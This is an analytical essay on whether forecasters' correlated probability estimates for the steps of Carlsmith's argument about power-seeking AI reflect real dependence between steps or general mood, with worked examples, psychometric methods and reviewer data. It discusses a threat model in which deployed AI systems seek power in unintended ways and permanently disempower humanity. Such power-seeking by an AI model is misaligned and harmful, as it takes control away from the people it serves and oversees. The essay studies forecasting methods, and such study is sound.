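# Whether forecasters' correlated estimates of AI risk steps reflect real dependence or general mood

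## The question and the competing explanations

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and permanently harm humanity, or even cause its extinction. Forecasters who estimate this risk often split the argument into steps, such as whether people can build sufficiently powerful systems, whether those systems prove hard to control, and whether the failures grow large enough to matter. They give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities together. Forecasters who give one step a higher probability than others do often give the other steps higher probabilities too.

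There are at least two possible explanations for that pattern. A forecaster may hold a considered view about a condition that affects several steps, such as how hard it is to make an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Or the forecaster may simply expect things to go badly, and each estimate may reflect that same expectation. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, suspected that many people first decide how bleak the future of AI looks and then answer every specific question from that overall impression. Heninger admitted having no good evidence for this beyond a vague sense that people's answers go together.

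### An argument in six steps

Most such estimates follow the template set out in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates searched two online forums for models of the risk that give a probability for every step and found eleven: Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it.

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). The argument concerns what happens by 2070.

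| Step | Claim | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
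| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Every figure after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of a step given that the earlier steps are true. Imagine a hundred equally likely futures. In 65 of them, people can build APS systems by 2070. Strong incentives exist in 80 percent of those 65, which leaves 52. Alignment proves difficult in 40 percent of the 52, which leaves about 21, and the remaining steps reduce the count to about five. This is why we multiply the probabilities. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where the bar means "given",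 and the rule extends to any number of steps. It holds whether or not the steps influence one another, as long as the forecaster assumes the earlier steps are true when judging the next.

Carlsmith had different doubts about different steps. Collections of specialised systems might do most of the useful work, leaving little incentive to build planning agents. Smaller accidents might alarm people in time to prevent trillion-dollar ones. And a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than humanity losing control of its future. But some worries recur across steps, such as careless or hurried developers, who are among the reasons for both alignment difficulty and high-impact failures.

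Carlsmith held all of these numbers loosely. The product is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without every step being true, and by May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10 percent. In a footnote, Carlsmith admits that the central estimate moves between about 1 and 10 percent "depending on my mood" and on which considerations are salient at the time. Changes that few readers would find remarkable individually can produce such a swing. If the first five figures each rise by about a seventh, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, the product doubles to roughly 10 percent.

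### Correlation across people and dependence between events

Writers on AI risk use "correlated" in two senses. Carlsmith warns that forecasters may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, which refers to dependence between events in the world, where one step being true makes another more or less likely. Heninger suspects that answers correlate across people, meaning that forecasters who give a higher number than others for one step tend to do the same for other steps.

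Forecasters' estimates for two events can be uncorrelated even when one event depends on the other, and they can be correlated even when the events are unrelated. Suppose four people in a seaside town estimate the chance of a great storm this winter, and two of them say 20 percent and two say 60. They also estimate the chance that the sea wall breaks if the storm comes. In each pair, one person says 30 percent and the other says 70. Whether the wall breaks depends heavily on the storm, since calm water will not break it. But the correlation across people is zero, because a person's estimate for the storm doesn't help predict their estimate for the wall. Suppose the four also estimate the chance that the town's football club loses its cup final in another city. The two who said 20 percent for the storm say 30, and the two who said 60 say 70. Their estimates for the storm and the final are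 perfectly correlated, although the two events are unrelated.

A correct conditional probability already includes the dependence between events. In his report, Carlsmith assigns alignment difficulty a 40 percent probability given strong incentives, but 35 percent in an appendix that compresses the argument into three steps and does not assume those incentives. Because he puts the probability of strong incentives at 80 percent, these figures imply only about a 15 percent probability of alignment difficulty without them. The 40 percent therefore already includes the link between incentives and alignment difficulty, and raising the final product because "the steps are correlated" would count that link twice.

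Dependence between events cannot by itself explain why estimates correlate across forecasters. If all forecasters held the same view of the steps and how they depend on each other, they would give the same six estimates, and there would be no variation to correlate. The correlation must come from something forecasters differ on, whether a belief about AI, temperament, a stake in the outcome or a way of handling percentages.

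### What could make the numbers go together

A shared driver is a condition that affects the probability of several steps at once. Forecasters who disagree about the condition therefore also disagree about each of those steps. Several people offered this explanation in reply to Heninger on the forum LessWrong. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that views on when powerful AI will arrive, how abruptly it will improve and how likely doom is "really should be heavily correlated", because an early or abrupt arrival leaves less time to prepare and correct mistakes. The commenter leogao reported answering most of Heninger's questions from one underlying model, and added that many combinations of answers would be incoherent.

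Nate Soares's estimates in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* could reflect either real dependence between the steps or general mood. On the three-step version, Soares gave about 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a total of 77 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 percent. Soares argues that a system mainly needs thinking of sufficient depth and quality to overpower humanity, and that its abilities will probably jump as that quality improves. Anyone who accepts this will expect little room for trial and error, and will be pessimistic about control and about recovery for the same reason. But a gloomy person may find this view persuasive because it is gloomy, and only then derive the numbers from it.

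One driver can explain only some of the correlation. Richard Korzekwa, who also replied to Heninger, described a common view that current research will by default lead to human-level AI with little warning. That view would explain pessimism about timelines, alignment and coordination. Korzekwa could not see how it supports other beliefs that often accompany it, such as that no warning accident will change anyone's behaviour, or that somebody will invest heavily in the technology despite serious efforts to stop it. A broader belief that institutions and civilisations are as hard to align as machines would partly explain these. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and thought the extra beliefs should in theory be only mildly correlated with views on timelines and speed.

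A coherent view can also combine alarming answers with reassuring ones. According to Heninger, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that short timelines go with slower, more gradual progress. If progress is gradual, useful AI starts speeding up research earlier, which brings the later stages closer. Kokotajlo accepts that mechanism but thinks other considerations outweigh it.

General outlook, the "mood" explanation in the strict sense, is a person's stable or passing tendency to expect good or bad outcomes whatever the subject. Heninger came to this explanation through a survey of climate experts. Heninger had expected those who predicted severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts to be less opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, but they were more opposed. Perhaps they were answering from a general sense of doom. One reader suggested instead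 that experts who have settled on cutting emissions see geoengineering as a competitor to their preferred solution. An observer who doesn't know the reasoning behind a cluster of opinions can easily mistake it for a mood.

The post *Red teaming existential risk from AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum attributes the position of worried experts to "a general foreboding about the future coupled with motivated reasoning". It draws on the psychologist Tali Sharot, who finds that people tend to be hopeful about their own lives and despondent about their country. If that is the relevant foreboding, it is not entirely general, since it concerns society rather than private life. A reader objected that people who are very optimistic about AI are just as likely to be biased, and that people should consider the arguments before the psychology.

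The halo effect is narrower than a general outlook. An overall impression of a thing affects judgments of its separate features, so a person who finds AI sinister will rate it as imminent, uncontrollable and disastrous while remaining relaxed about pandemics or asteroids. Heninger names it as a related bias, together with "mood affiliation", in which people respond to an argument's effect on the mood around an issue rather than to the argument itself. Heninger did not think either fitted perfectly, because people with uniformly bleak answers tend to have detailed arguments for them, which feels less like an emotional reaction.

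Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion that one wants or has a stake in. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng lists what people may gain from alarm: attention, investors who conclude that a technology able to destroy the world must be valuable, and regulation that burdens competitors. Ng also describes people who begin with mild warnings, receive praise, and then feel bound to stay consistent with what they have said. Ng concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. Carlsmith has a related worry about the report itself. Most of the people Carlsmith talks to most about these issues already worry about them, and Carlsmith expects this to influence the estimates in ways that are difficult to correct.

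People who are not worried about AI may be engaging in motivated reasoning too. Those who earn their living from AI have a reason to find the arguments for its danger weak, and almost anyone would rather not believe that it may kill their children, which is ordinary wishful thinking. In the forum discussion of Carlsmith's report, one commenter suggested that people might also give low estimates to protect their own credibility or their field's. A related effect, the coherence shift, requires no stake in the conclusion. As people move toward a conclusion, they may change how they rate separate arguments until all of them support it.

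The most mundane explanation is that forecasters differ in how willing they are to give high probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 80 percent cannot get a six-step product higher than 26 percent, whatever the evidence, while one who is willing to write 95 percent can reach 74. Carlsmith lists reluctance to give very high figures among the hazards of long arguments, along with the difficulty of imagining that earlier steps have come true. People probably differ in both respects, and those who have trouble imagining the earlier steps as true will tend to give low estimates for the later ones without being optimists. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) reports asking superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy on short-range questions, whether their multiplied-out figure differed from a direct estimate for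 this sort of reason. As a group, they gave higher estimates than Carlsmith on the first three steps and lower ones on the last three, so they were not uniformly more pessimistic or more optimistic.

The answer affects how forecasts should be combined and whether one person's six pessimistic estimates count as six judgments, one judgment about a cause the steps share, or hardly a judgment about AI at all. Bates, for instance, arrived at a risk of about 1.6 percent by repeatedly drawing each step's estimate at random from a pool of 42 survey respondents, but concedes that this method is very fragile if the estimates are correlated. Mixing people's answers this way discards information if each person's estimates are correlated for a good reason, but it may be an improvement if only a mood connects them.

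## What each explanation predicts

Believing that the steps share a driver should affect a forecaster's estimates of the later steps differently than a gloomy outlook would. An invented example shows why.

### Hard worlds and easy worlds

Suppose that alignment is either hard or easy, and that the argument for catastrophe has three steps. Each step has a 90 percent probability if alignment is hard and a 20 percent probability if it is easy. In either case, the steps are independent of one another. Two forecasters accept all of this and disagree only about how likely alignment is to be hard. The optimist says 20 percent, and the pessimist says 80 percent.

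The optimist's estimate for step one averages over the two worlds: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. For step two, the optimist must assume that step one has come true, which happens far more often when alignment is hard. This assumption raises the probability of the hard world from 20 percent to 0.18/0.34, or about 53 percent, and makes the second estimate 57 percent. Assuming that the first two steps have come true raises the probability of the hard world to 84 percent and makes the third estimate 78 percent. The pessimist already expected the hard world, so they learn less from each step.

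| Forecaster | Step one | Step two | Step three | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 34% | 57% | 78% | 15% |
| Pessimist | 76% | 86% | 89% | 58% |
| Gap between them in log-odds | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | |
| Optimist's beliefs plus constant gloom | 76% | 89% | 96% | 65% |
| Gap between gloomy forecaster and optimist in log-odds | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | |

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p). Adding a constant to a forecaster's log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting estimate, and never takes a probability past 100 percent. The optimist's 34 percent is −0.66 in log-odds and the pessimist's 76 percent is 1.15, so the first gap is 1.8.

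The gap between the two forecasters' estimates for a step shrinks, although they never come to agree about alignment. Each true step multiplies both forecasters' odds on the hard world by 4.5, so those odds stay sixteen times apart. But their estimates for a step are both approaching 90 percent, the most anyone in this example can give, however sure they are that alignment is hard.

The gloomy forecaster in the table shares the optimist's beliefs about alignment but expects things to go badly, and so adds the same 1.8 to every step. The first two resulting estimates are similar to the pessimist's, but the third is 96 percent, which no belief about how hard alignment is could justify.

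This difference would be easy to miss in practice, because both gaps narrow when measured in percentage points. The pessimist and the optimist differ by 42, 29 and 11 points on the three steps, and the gloomy forecaster and the optimist differ by 42, 32 and 17. The correlation across people does not distinguish the two explanations either. Forecasters who give a higher number for step one also give higher numbers for steps two and three, whether the crowd differs only in how likely they think the hard world is or only in gloom.

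### Where the example breaks down

The steps in a real argument depend on more than one underlying question. Suppose the third step depends on whether governments are competent, not on alignment. If the 90 and 20 percent stay the same, and the optimist and the pessimist disagree about governments as much as they do about alignment, the gaps are 1.8, 1.6 and 1.8. An observer who knew only about alignment would see a nearly constant gap and suspect general mood, when the forecasters also disagreed about governments. They might have a reason for being gloomy about both, such as Korzekwa's suggestion that institutions are as hard to align as machines.

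The example also assumes that people update correctly on the earlier steps. If neither forecaster updates, the optimist gives 34 percent three times, which multiplies to 4 percent, and the pessimist gives 76 percent three times, which multiplies to 44 percent. Their gap stays at 1.8 at every step, as it would with a constant mood.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argues that people update too little on earlier steps when they estimate later ones. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at about 2 percent overall. Once Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets put his chance of passing the last two at 74 percent, while Silver's numbers implied 25 percent. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably pictured the Trump of 2015 in the later stages, without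 revising that picture to account for four surprising victories.

One forecast is weak evidence of a general tendency. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his estimates were already conditional, and he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another commenter recalled that top forecasters in a large tournament, the Good Judgment Project, used the method all the time. But an anonymous reader pointed out a dependence that even a careful forecaster can miss. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make nine of the ten things that might prevent revival less likely. The reader doubted that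 anyone could make such corrections across some thirty probabilities.

A shrinking gap is therefore some evidence for a shared driver, but a constant gap is compatible with almost anything.

### Six tests

Other comparisons separate the explanations better. "Number habits" in the table are differences in how willing people are to write down a high percentage.

| Test | Shared driver | General outlook | Halo effect | Motivated reasoning | Number habits |
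|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which steps correlate? | Those the driver affects | All | All | Those the favoured conclusion needs | All |
| Do estimates of unrelated risks correlate with them? | No | Yes | No | Only if the forecaster has a stake in those too | Yes |
| Do people who expect fast AI progress also give later steps high numbers? | Yes, if speed leaves less time to fix mistakes | No, if they think of progress as good | Only if AI already seems sinister | Yes, if the conclusion needs it | Yes |
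| Does the correlation disappear once everyone assumes the same thing about the driver? | Yes | No | No | Mostly not | No |
| What does news about one step change? | Linked steps, perhaps in opposite directions | Everything, if the news is upsetting | Every AI step, if AI now seems better or worse | The conclusion as little as possible | No prediction |
| Do stakes and distance from feedback matter? | Little | Distance may | Distance may | Both | No |

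Forecasters who think alignment is hard have a reason to give high probabilities for Carlsmith's steps on alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment. They have much less reason to do so for the last step, whether humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith says this depends largely on what sort of future the AI systems would create, including whether they would be conscious and whether intelligent minds converge on similar goals. A generally gloomy outlook should raise estimates for this step along with the rest.

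**Unrelated risks.** This test works only if the other risks are unrelated to AI risk. A forecaster who distrusts governments can have a coherent reason to worry about AI, pandemics and nuclear war. A large asteroid impact is a better comparison because an asteroid's path doesn't depend on politics or software.

**Fast progress.** Most of the steps sound like bad news, but the ones about timelines and incentives don't. They are that people can build powerful AI soon, and that it will be useful and widely wanted. In most fields, an optimist would make these forecasts. Someone who expects things in general to go badly should expect AI to disappoint.

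Carlsmith's argument depends on AI being useful enough to deploy. Nobody will deploy a system that plainly fails to do what they want, so the danger comes mainly from systems that perform well in testing. Carlsmith compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees, much cleverer than people, that scientists keep in a laboratory and reward with food. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for their employers, so in a pandemic or a close race somebody will give them influence in the outside world. A forecaster convinced by this will think that more useful AI poses a greater risk. If forecasters who expect fast, useful AI also give high probabilities of disempowerment, a general tendency to expect the worst is a poor explanation, because useful AI would ordinarily be good news. The test works less well on people who have read a lot about AI risk, because they may have come to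 see fast progress as bad news.

**Assuming the same driver.** The reasoning behind this test comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) retells his example of a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. On one night in ten the food is bad, and each then has an 80 percent chance of falling ill, against 10 percent on other nights. Each is therefore ill on 17 percent of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 3 percent of nights, but both are ill on about 7 percent. Yet anyone who knows whether the food was bad learns nothing more about one actor's health from the other's. In Reichenbach's terms, the food "screens off" the two illnesses from each other.

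Forecasters can do something similar by answering the same questions twice, first assuming that alignment is hard and then assuming that it is easy. In the invented example, the optimist and the pessimist both answer 90 percent the first time and 20 percent the second. The gloomy forecaster, still adding 1.8, answers 98 percent and 61 percent. The difference is clearest when alignment is assumed to be easy, because the gloomy forecaster stays worried even without the main reason to worry.

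Asking people how hard they think alignment is, and adjusting for the answer statistically, would be less informative. If a mood also raises that answer, adjusting for it removes some of the mood too, so the correlation falls even though there is no real driver. If the question is imprecise, some correlation remains even when the driver explains all of it. Correlation that remains after the test may also come from a second driver that nobody asked about. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two commuters who don't know each other but both dislike full trains and like dining cars. Knowing that this morning's train is full does not make their choices independent, because they may both still be responding to the dining car.

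**News.** In the invented example, news that step one has come true raises the optimist's estimate of step two from 34 to 57 percent. Upsetting news can have the same effect through mood, so the most informative news is news that makes some steps more likely and others less likely. A serious but contained AI accident, for example, would suggest that alignment is hard but might also make disempowerment less likely. Carlsmith expects accidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans on certain systems, and points out that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power. After such an AI accident, someone reasoning about causes might raise their estimate that alignment is hard and lower their estimate of disempowerment, while a darker mood would raise both.

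Motivated reasoners can be expected to protect their conclusion. If bad news for their position forces them to lower the probability of one step, they may find reasons to raise another, so their overall estimate hardly changes. But this is hard to distinguish from honest reconsideration unless the forecaster wrote down beforehand what each piece of news would mean.

**Stakes and feedback.** People with money or a reputation at stake should be more prone to motivated reasoning, especially on questions that nobody will settle for decades, where a convenient answer carries no penalty. Mood may also matter more where there are few facts to correct it. But comparisons between people with and without a stake are hard to interpret, because beliefs also lead people to acquire stakes. Carlsmith, who chose to work on existential risk and to write the report, acknowledges being "heavily selected for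 concern", like the colleagues the report warns about. Someone who concludes that AI may kill everyone has good reason to take a job preventing it, and someone who finds this absurd has good reason to build AI. They would disagree in the pattern that motivated reasoning predicts even if neither was biased.

### Why factor analysis cannot name what it finds

A researcher with a table of many people's answers might hope to skip all this and look for the mood directly. The usual tool is factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that could account for the correlations among many answers. In the simplest version there is one factor. Each person has a score on it, f, and each question has a loading, λ, which measures how strongly the answers depend on f. A person's answer to question j, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

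answer to question j = λⱼ × f + something specific to that question.

The predicted correlation between two questions is then the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56.

In this formula, f could be the person's belief about how hard alignment is, their temperament, or their dislike of large percentages. In the invented example, a group of forecasters who differ only about alignment would produce one strong factor, and so would a group who differ only in gloom. The analysis usually starts from correlations, which ignore how widely people's answers to each question are spread, so it loses the shrinking gap, one of the few differences between the two groups.

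Psychiatric researchers have had a similar debate for years. People with symptoms of one mental disorder often have symptoms of others, and factor analyses find a general factor, called *p*, behind them. *Going “Up” to Move Forward* reports little consensus on what *p* is; researchers have interpreted it as neuroticism, disordered thought, impaired functioning and impulsivity. In *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population*, the items most closely tied to the general factor concerned depression and repeated intrusive thoughts. The paper warns that this factor may reflect something common to those particular problems rather than a general liability to mental illness. Similarly, a "general factor of doom" from a survey that asked mostly about alignment might be a belief about alignment.

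More elaborate models help only a little. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* describes several ways of modelling the same symptoms. In a higher-order model, symptoms form groups, and the groups are correlated because they share a general factor. In a bifactor model, every symptom depends directly on the general factor and also on a narrower factor that is uncorrelated with it. For AI forecasts, a bifactor model could include a general factor behind all six steps and a narrower one behind the steps that depend on alignment. The number of steps a factor affects doesn't show whether it reflects mood or reasoning, because a belief that civilisation handles new technology badly could affect all six, and a halo around the word "alignment" could affect only three. Researchers also dispute whether statistical fit can settle which structure is right.

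*On the Meaning of the “P Factor” in Symmetrical Bifactor Models* recommends choosing one domain in advance as the reference. The general factor then means whatever that domain measures, and the remaining factors represent what the other domains contain beyond it. Researchers should not call the general factor general psychopathology unless they have assessed that directly. For forecasts, this would mean using several questions about alignment, or several about asteroids and football, as the reference and seeing how much correlation they leave unexplained. Researchers would also have to measure mood before concluding that the general factor is mood.

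### Traits and methods

People's answers depend partly on how they are asked. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every psychological test as a combination of the trait it is meant to measure and a method, such as an interview or a questionnaire. Two tests may correlate because their traits are related or because they use the same method. Psychologists call the second source common method variance.

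Campbell and Fiske trace the discovery of this problem to halo effects. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which he judged too high to be believable. His argument relied on common sense about how high the correlation should be, as does the suspicion that forecasters' answers about AI are too closely correlated. This reasoning works for voices and intelligence but less well for AI, where people disagree about which steps should be related.

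Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should agree better than measures of different traits, even when the different traits are measured by the same method, but often they don't. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates' overall opinion of each child apparently affected every rating.

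Another of their examples is closer to a general factor of doom. In it, an apparent general attitude toward authority came mostly from the interviews used to measure it. Researchers interviewed 57 people about their fathers and their bosses, and the two attitudes correlated at 0.64. When the same people described their fathers and bosses using a checklist of traits, the correlation was only 0.23. Attitudes toward the boss in the interview also had almost no relation to attitudes toward the boss on the checklist, with a correlation of −0.10.

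For forecasts, the steps take the place of traits, and the methods are different ways of asking, such as percentages, bets, rankings, or questions about the chance that things go well. Carlsmith made a small start by rewriting the argument in positive terms, so that 65 percent for powerful AI by 2070 became 35 percent against it. But Carlsmith deliberately made the two sets of answers consistent and was already used to thinking in the original six steps, so the rewrite was hardly a second method. A better test would give the two versions to different groups, or to the same people months apart. This would reveal forecasters who dislike large numbers, because their chances of success and failure would add up to less than 100 percent.

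General pessimism would pass this test, because someone who expects failure will say so whether the question is about failure or success, and will bet accordingly. Campbell and Fiske remark that the line between trait and method depends on what the researcher wants to measure, since one researcher may be studying what another wants to exclude. Because temperament affects a person's answers however the questions are asked, only questions on other subjects can expose it.

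The method is also hard to apply to AI because forecasters all judge the same future. In studies of halo effects, raters usually judge many people, so a researcher can check whether two raters agree about which people are honest. To produce comparable data, AI forecasters would have to judge several technologies or several possible futures, and perhaps rate how controllable and how harmful each is. Even with such data, the analysis would be difficult. Marsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that researchers still have no agreed model for separating traits from methods, and that the distinction itself is often ambiguous.

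### When temperament sets the starting point

The explanations can also be true together. Suppose the pessimist in the invented example gives the hard world 80 percent because of a gloomy temperament, the optimist gives it 20 percent because of a cheerful one, and both reason correctly from there. Their gap shrinks as it should, and they agree completely once told which world they are in. They would look like reasoners on most of the tests, but their temperaments would also show up in their estimates of unrelated risks. Finding both results in the same people would be good evidence for the mixed case.

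The economist Robin Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that a pessimist who learns where the 80 percent came from must at least give up the difference between that estimate and an optimist's. A prior is the probability a person starts from before considering the evidence. Hanson requires people's priors to fit with their beliefs about the process that produced those priors. Suppose you think that a genetic lottery gave you your mother's optimism and your sister your father's pessimism, and that it could as easily have gone the other way, whatever the world is like. Then your optimism carries no information about the world, and you cannot consistently rely on it to disagree with your sister.

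In Hanson's framework, two people can keep different priors only if each thinks that their own prior would have been different had the facts been different, and that the other's prior tracks the facts only to the extent that it agrees with their own. Inherited pessimism gives no support for such beliefs, because people would inherit it whether or not alignment was hard. Hanson thinks the same problem arises for attitudes that children copy from the adults around them, since we have little reason to believe that some children are better than others at copying the true ones.

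The philosopher Katia Vavova is more lenient in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016). Vavova starts from a worry of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that people from Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while people from Harvard, who knew the same arguments, tended to reject it. But nearly every belief has some such accident in its history, and if every such accident discredited the belief, we could hardly believe anything.

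Vavova therefore proposes that an accidental influence should reduce confidence only when it gives a person good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that does not rest on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. In one of Vavova's examples, people read some data and become convinced that pets help chronically ill patients. The experimenters then tell them that a hidden message in a video had primed half of them to interpret the data that way. A participant cannot dismiss this by rereading the data and finding it as persuasive as before, because a primed person would find the same. The pessimist is in a similar position if temperament affects which arguments seem convincing. Reviewing the case for alignment difficulty will not help much. A record of the pessimist's forecasts on other subjects might help, because it would show whether their temperament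 has tended to make their forecasts too pessimistic.

Some philosophers would say that neither forecaster needs to revise their estimate, because the same evidence can support more than one rational opinion. Vavova replies that even these philosophers must accept that people can make errors by their own standards. Someone who intends to weigh evidence regardless of mood, and finds that mood has been determining how they weigh it, has made such an error on any view.

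Hanson and Vavova disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Hanson wants people to have some reason to think their own starting point is better than others' before they rely on it. Vavova rejects a demand of this kind because nobody can independently justify all their beliefs at once, and instead asks for a positive reason to suspect an error. For AI forecasters, both views may lead to much the same conclusion. Vavova still concludes that Cohen should lose confidence, because Cohen considered Oxford and Harvard equally good, yet they produced opposite beliefs. If cheerful and gloomy researchers read the same arguments and reach opposite views on alignment, and neither temperament has the better record, they are in Cohen's position.

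A forecaster who loses confidence in the starting point can keep the rest of the forecast. In the invented example, the optimist and the pessimist agree on what follows if alignment is hard and what follows if it is easy. If both gave a 50 percent chance that alignment is hard, they would give the three steps 55, 77 and 87 percent, for a total of 37 percent, which is also the average of their original totals.

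## How strongly estimates of the steps correlate

Heninger had only a vague sense that people's estimates of the steps correlate. Three groups have estimated every step of Carlsmith's argument or a close variant, so this can be checked. The correlation is moderate among reviewers of Carlsmith's report, mostly involves one step among the forum readers Bates surveyed, and is almost zero among superforecasters.

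### Nine reviewers

Carlsmith's employer asked various people to review a draft of the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve of these reviews are public, and nine of them give a figure for each of the six steps. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Six steps multiplied | Reviewer's own total |
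|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
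| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |

Carlsmith did not publish the multiplied column or the correlations that follow. They are simple arithmetic on these nine rows.

The six steps form fifteen pairs, of which twelve correlate positively and three negatively. The average correlation is 0.30. It is 0.31 when calculated from the reviewers' rankings on each step instead of their percentages, so a few extreme estimates do not explain the result. If estimates of the six steps were unrelated, the rankings would agree this well only about 1% of the time.

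Estimates of alignment difficulty and disempowerment have by far the strongest correlation, at 0.91. Thorstad's estimates for both are tiny, but the correlation is still 0.86 without them. A shared belief about how hard alignment is would explain this correlation, but it should also connect both steps to high-impact failures, and those correlations are only 0.35 and 0.27.

One person accounts for most of that shortfall. The first anonymous reviewer gave alignment difficulty 80 percent and disempowerment 90 percent, but high-impact failures only 10 percent, a pattern that a general expectation of doom would not produce. This reviewer was optimistic that warning shots, smaller accidents that alarm people in time, would prevent the large failures. Without this reviewer, the two weak correlations rise to 0.82 and 0.78. Excluding people after seeing their answers can easily produce misleading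 results, but here the reason for the unusual answer is on record.

Other reviewers also raised warning shots. Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI depends on them, and that suitable ones could fail to occur for many reasons. Nanda wanted Carlsmith to treat them as a separate variable. These reviewers had therefore themselves identified a factor that affects several steps.

Estimates of timelines and incentives correlate at −0.43. Someone who tends to give high probabilities should give them for both, but Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel thought powerful AI fairly unlikely by 2070 and the incentives to build it strong, while Thorstad thought the reverse. Estimates of timelines and disempowerment correlate at 0.54. Reviewers who expect powerful AI sooner tend to worry more about losing control of it, which is hard to explain by a general tendency to expect disappointment.

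Nine people are too few to estimate the correlation between any single pair of steps reliably. If the true correlation were 0.30, a sample of this size could easily give zero or 0.75. Leaving out Thorstad changes the correlation between incentives and alignment difficulty from 0.38 to −0.29, and raises the one between timelines and alignment difficulty from 0.48 to 0.89. The average over all fifteen pairs changes less, to 0.32.

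Inviting known pessimists and known sceptics would also exaggerate the correlation compared with a random group, because a person reaches a very high total only by giving high figures for every step. The incomplete reviews could change the result in either direction. Soares gave high figures throughout, but answered on the three-step version. A second anonymous reviewer was almost certain that powerful AI will arrive by 2070 but gave disempowerment a probability far below 1 percent.

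### Keeping answers together or mixing them

The scrambling test measures how much these correlations affect the final risk. The reviewers' nine products average 11.2 percent. The test then picks a reviewer at random for each of the six steps, so the timelines figure may come from one reviewer and the incentives figure from another. The products of all 531,441 possible combinations average 5.6 percent.

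Nobody has to work through them all, because the average product of independent draws equals the product of the averages. For two steps with estimates x and y,

average of (x × y) = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y.

The covariance is positive when people who give a higher x also tend to give a higher y. Scrambling the answers makes it zero. With six steps, combinations of more than two steps also matter, so a few people who give high estimates for every step can have a large effect. Kokotajlo and Lifland contribute almost three quarters of the 11.2 percent. Without Kokotajlo, the intact average is 7.1 percent and the scrambled average is 4.0 percent.

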